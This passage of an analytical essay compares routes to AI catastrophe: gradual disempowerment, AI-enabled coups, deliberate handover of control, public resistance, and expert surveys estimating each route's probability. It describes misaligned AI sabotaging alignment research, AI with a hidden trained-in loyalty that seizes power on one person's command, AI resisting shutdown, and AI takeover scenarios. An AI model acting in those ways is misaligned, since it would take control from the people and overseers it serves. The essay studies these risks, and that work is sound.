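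The co-author expects the trade-off between safety and competitiveness to recur. Even an obedient AI might offer to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and its owners might accept. After seven such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below half. Or suppose A and B started at the same size, and safety work shrank B relative to A by 1% every month. After ten years, B would be only about 30% of A's size.

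Nobody knows whether the burden of making AI safe will be one-off or permanent. But in both examples the disaster comes through AI that may not be aligned, so neither shows that obedient AI would disempower everyone. They do show that inventing a way to align AI isn't enough if competition stops people from using it.

Another author described a case in which people do have loyal AI. He compared humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans faithfully represent the monkeys, but others work only to grow their own companies or governments. These organizations keep bidding for the forest and taxing it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

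The comparison only works if some humans in the city serve no monkey. If every AI obeyed a person, the nearest equivalent would be some monkeys using their human representatives to take the forest from other monkeys. That would be terrible for most monkeys, but some would still be in control.

It is less clear whether loyal AI would help people reach agreements. AI diplomats might settle an arms race that human diplomats couldn't, or they might commit their countries to threats from which neither could back down. Davidson is optimistic because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. A co-author replied that there may be no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. A leader might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Davidson's view seems more plausible while there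 are few leaders and their own survival is at stake, but less so if the harm would affect other people or come much later.

### Whether AI could stay slightly misaligned

Gradual disempowerment is easier to imagine if AI doesn't seek power but doesn't quite serve people's interests either. Davidson doubts that AI would stay this way, because millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would have years to research alignment. If they were already mostly aligned, they should make their successors better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover.

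He then wrote the best case he could for the view he was criticising. In this scenario, about 20 companies lead in AI, and hundreds of others adapt and sell their products. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and helps them get ahead of other people, so companies offer less and less AI that is truthful about long-term dangers. People who benefit adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI deserves to use resources for its own purposes. Countries fail to agree on limits because none will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify that it is keeping its promises. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that gives them a tiny amount of value and diverts more than 99% to its own ends.

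Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Companies will have to make AI truthful about anything customers can check, and that truthfulness may carry over to subjects they can't. He finds extinction less plausible than wasted resources, because people would try much harder to save their own lives than to decide how humanity uses distant stars.

He would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem starts to appear, since people will then understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Kulveit had already argued against this kind of delay because, before such AI arrives, weaker systems will have spread through the institutions that build it and made people less necessary to them. He also complained that people pass the problem from one institution to another. They expect the state to share out the economy's wealth, and culture and democracy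 to keep the state honest, although all of these would be losing their need for people at the same time.

Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in good condition, given that they start that way. The question is fair, because their influence on one another doesn't show whether they will improve or decline. Kulveit expects decline because their good condition depends largely on their need for people. If he is right, waiting is risky even when the harm is slow, because people may lose the power to demand a fix before they notice the problem.

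### Power for a few

Even if Davidson's criticism is right, people outside the small group that he expects to keep control would still lose it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how such a group could seize power deliberately. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to do this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

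*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently need other people. A president who orders the army to close parliament needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and civil servants to keep the government running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. If AI did all these jobs and obeyed only the president, nobody could refuse.

The loyalty could also be hidden. An engineer might train a military AI to behave normally until one particular person told it to seize the capital. A few officials might also get exclusive access to AI that was better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and use it to gain enough power to stage a coup.

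Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to forbid such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If the army and the police used AI from different companies, a plotter would have to corrupt both.

This argument is stronger than the one for universal disempowerment because it assumes only an ambitious person and AI that follows orders. Ordinary progress on alignment could even increase the danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that anyone with a near-monopoly on aligned AI capable of dominating humanity would have more power than any person can be trusted with. Developers could reduce the risk by training AI to refuse unlawful orders, but this would make it less obedient, and somebody would still have to decide which orders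 were lawful.

A coup might also lead to the AI takeover that making AI obedient was supposed to prevent. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* noted that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it in the process. If the AI were misaligned, they would have given it control of the country.

A small group could also end up with all the power without plotting to get it. One name for this is the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of states that live off oil. As governments stop needing their citizens' work, power passes gradually to the officials, executives and investors who control AI. Markets and competition can produce this result even if none of them breaks the law or wants it to happen.

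Davidson accepts that this risk is real and considers it importantly different from a coup as a route to concentrated power. He is more worried about coups, because they would concentrate power further. But the curse may be harder to stop, since there would be no plotters to arrest and each step would be legal. For most people the result could be much like gradual disempowerment, and if the arrangement became permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe of the kind Greaves describes in Secret lock-in.

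### Giving up control on purpose

Some people would hand the world to AI deliberately. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports meeting people in San Francisco who regard this as one of the better possible futures. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent human disempowerment wasn't his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see where else superintelligence would lead, and he thought disempowerment was much better than everyone dying.

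Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, as saying that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Davidson makes a more modest case for letting AI decide. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares keeping important decisions from a better-qualified AI to letting a ten-year-old make them.

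This route differs from gradual disempowerment because people give up control intentionally, to get better decisions. It could happen without a race between companies or misaligned AI, but someone would have to decide on behalf of everyone else. Teslo asks how most of humanity would have consented, and doubts that anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. Duvenaud answers such arguments by saying that people should keep control for now so that they can decide later whether to create such a future.

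His answer is persuasive because if people hand over power permanently and turn out to be wrong about the AI, they can't take the power back. People who keep control can still hand it over later if it turns out that AI would govern better, although they will have lost something by waiting. Delegating decisions that people can reverse is much safer, and most of the benefits Davidson describes could begin that way.

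### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios treat the public as passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it. A company that replaces its staff with AI may gain money and political influence, which help it replace more people. But the dismissed workers may organise, elect a hostile government or wreck the machines.

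Workers have resisted new machines before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and poisoning training data. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

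Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on AI companies for their living and people AI has pushed aside. He also expects the conflict to develop differently from place to place. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, while China's government has tighter control over both companies and public debate. It would therefore be surprising if people lost influence uniformly across the world.

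He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society that occurs before superintelligence exists, because people expect it to arrive. If enough people believed that AI was about to end human control, they might force governments to stop it, and the prediction would then be wrong because people had believed it.

Jedlička is right that a passive public is implausible, but resistance may not succeed. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom. He acknowledges that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power for decades, and that a gradual decline could last a long time before any revolt.

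Duvenaud's version of the gradual view includes conflict, which he expects to make things worse. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, a government might decide it could no longer tolerate the civil disobedience it allows today. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because it wouldn't need them to get to work. Every political party might promise to protect human jobs, but none could keep the promise if doing so meant falling behind other countries.

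The result would depend on whether the backlash came before AI had replaced most workers and police, because strikes and protests would be much less effective afterwards. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which people notice the danger early.

So far, there has been no collapse in employment to set off such a revolt. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

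The accuracy of the layoff count depends on the companies' explanations. An employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or fail to mention AI when it was the real cause. But Jedlička's argument depends less on the true cause than on whom the public holds responsible.

Low unemployment can also hide a decline in people's bargaining power. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. They still had jobs, but many had moved into work that AI might take over next.

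## How likely each route is thought to be

Most published estimates of AI risk give a single total. People in the field call theirs *p(doom)*, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% might be thinking only of a sudden takeover or counting every way people could lose control. Few researchers have divided their totals by route, and the most detailed attempts are several years old.

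### A survey of safety researchers in 2020

The most direct comparison of routes is now mainly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* contrasts it with earlier surveys that asked only for a total. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

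- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, as in part 2 of *What failure looks like*.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in part 1.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
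- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, except for "other scenarios", which got 20%. Few respondents thought the routes were equally likely, even though the medians were close. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

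The wording also reduced the share for the gradual route. Part 1 counted only if neither of the first two scenarios also occurred, so if people slowly lost influence and AI systems then rebelled, the catastrophe counted as a rebellion. Gradual disempowerment by obedient AI and collapse from accumulated damage had no category of their own, so respondents who expected them may have chosen "other scenarios".

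About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. They may now find a quick takeover less plausible, or they may think another catastrophe would probably happen first.

### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023, Paul Christiano published separate guesses for several bad outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects:

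| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that people build takes over | 15% |
| AI that people build doesn't take over, but builds smarter AI that does | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| Total: humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

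He defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. Slightly more than half of the total probability involves no AI takeover. His examples for the last 15% are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Some of these could happen gradually, but the ten-year limit excludes a decline that lasts for generations. The 22% for takeover also includes both quick and patient takeovers.

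Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and that only the first 15% had much to do with his work. The difference between 7% and 9% is therefore not meaningful. Still, he evidently thought that preventing a takeover would leave a lot of risk.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, separated extinction by intent. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. They also gave these estimates:

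| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI, intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI, unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Human misuse of AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The groups disagreed about how the risks ranked as well as how large they were. The concerned group considered intentional killing by AI 24 times as likely as extinction through misuse, while the sceptics considered misuse slightly more likely. These rows concern intent to kill, so they don't show how likely either group thought an intended takeover was.

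The two groups were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The researchers asked about extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

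The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although a 70% chance of no such outcome leaves only 30%. Each figure is a median, and a different person may be in the middle for each question, so the figures don't have to add up to 100% even though the outcomes can't overlap.

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

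A catastrophe after 2200 could still be sudden, such as a war lasting a few hours, so the sceptics' late dates don't mean that they expect a gradual one.

Faster economic growth would not settle the argument either. Participants considered how their estimate of the risk would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

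The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants. A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged.

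The 20% and 0.12% figures also leave out disempowerment, such as a rich world in which people have permanently lost all influence. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. One reader, who expected the economy to boom after a takeover, thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes worth worrying about.

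### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted that nobody had good data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The large surveys of 2026 haven't provided that data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

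These totals aren't split by intent. The five-year window also excludes the slowest disasters. If AI caused the deaths of 1% of people every year for 50 years, about 40% would die, but never as many as 10% in any five years. Permanent disempowerment that killed nobody wouldn't count either.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. This somewhat supports the expectation of accidents and misuse, but people could recover from nearly all disasters of that size.

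Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with practical precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

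This division by subject only partly matches the routes. Power could become centralised through a sudden coup or decades of competition, and either could be deliberate. The threshold is also far below an existential catastrophe.

In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not separate the two outcomes, but one respondent put extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment a significant possibility. Most respondents wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. They may have thought the first problem was neglected rather than more likely.

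### Why the estimates can't be added

Eighteen risks of 10% each can't be added to get the chance of a catastrophe, because the total would be 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all came from one event, such as a war that also wrecked the economy and ended democracy, it could be as low as 10%. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a similar warning about its arguments, several of which concern the same chain of events.

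One route can lead to another, so a forecaster who adds the risk of coups to the risk of AI takeovers will count some futures twice.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid double counting by dividing all possible futures according to whether a particular catastrophe happens:

p_existential = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E and not C)

C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and p_cat is its probability. E is a permanent existential outcome, which may be extinction, irreversible collapse or the permanent loss of human influence. Q_cat is the probability of avoiding E if C happens. P(E and not C) is the probability that E happens without C, and p_existential is the total probability of E.

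For illustration, suppose p_cat is 20% and Q_cat is 90%. The first term is then 2%. If P(E and not C) is 5%, the total is 7%, and most of the risk comes from futures without the catastrophe. If nothing else changed, halving the chance of the catastrophe would lower the total only to 6%.

Gradual disempowerment can fall in the second term, since it needs no disaster. But a long decline that ended in the catastrophe would belong in the first, so the two terms don't separate gradual routes from sudden ones. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of the quantities. Experts in the 2026 surveys mostly answered questions about something like p_cat, so their answers give little information about whether people would recover or how much risk lies in the second term.

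### Routes that compete in time

A slow route can end in catastrophe only if no faster route does so first. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden takeover has a 3% chance of happening each year and that a gradual loss of control takes 15 years. The chance of reaching year 15 without a sudden takeover is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%. If the gradual loss is then completed in half of those cases, the gradual route accounts for about 32% of all cases and the sudden route for about 37%.

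The ranking depends heavily on the 3%:

| Yearly chance of sudden takeover | Sudden takeover within 15 years | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 43% |
| 2% | 26% | 37% |
| 3% | 37% | 32% |
| 5% | 54% | 23% |
| 10% | 79% | 10% |

The routes are equally likely if the yearly chance is about 2.7%. Two forecasters who put the yearly chance at 2% and 3% would therefore disagree about which route was more likely, although neither could justify such a precise figure.

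In every row, the gradual process has the same 50% chance of succeeding if nothing interrupts it. Someone who expects a sudden takeover may therefore give the gradual route a low probability without thinking that society could resist it. Safety work that prevents sudden takeovers would also reduce the total risk by less than it seems to. Cutting the yearly chance of sudden takeover from 3% to 1% would lower its overall probability by about 23 percentage points, but the total risk would fall by only about 11 points, because half of those cases would end in a gradual loss of control instead.

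The example assumes that the routes don't affect each other. If growing dependence on AI made a takeover easier, the yearly chance of a takeover would rise over the 15 years, and the gradual process would be partly responsible for the catastrophe in some of the worlds counted as sudden takeovers.

### What the numbers can support

People's estimates often cover different risks or assume different responses to them. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% covers only power-seeking AI. The figure of more than 90% from MIRI's leaders assumes that governments don't respond aggressively. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that people build at 15%, given the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it, and at about 50% if nobody tried. Part of the apparent gap between him and MIRI therefore comes from different assumptions about what people will do, but they still disagree greatly about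 the danger.

The estimates also depend on who was asked. People who attend a meeting about existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is serious. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Their study is better evidence of the reasons for disagreement, since participants spent weeks on the arguments and could summarise the other side's views well.

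Small changes in a question can greatly change the estimates people give. In another 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and roughly 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Vague scenarios add to the problem. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an AI Impacts survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's extinction question did not specify how extinction would happen.

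AI Impacts knows of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about which route is most likely, though they are better evidence that experts don't agree on one. Comparing one person's estimates with each other is more informative than comparing surveys, because the definitions are more likely to stay the same. For example, Davidson guesses that universal disempowerment by aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as the alternatives. This clearly shows that he would worry about the alternatives first, even if the factor of ten is very rough.

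A more useful survey would ask which route will pass the point of no return first, and when. It would ask separately whether any AI will intend the loss of control and whether people will die. Keeping the answers separate, instead of combining them into a single total, would show which questions respondents disagree on.
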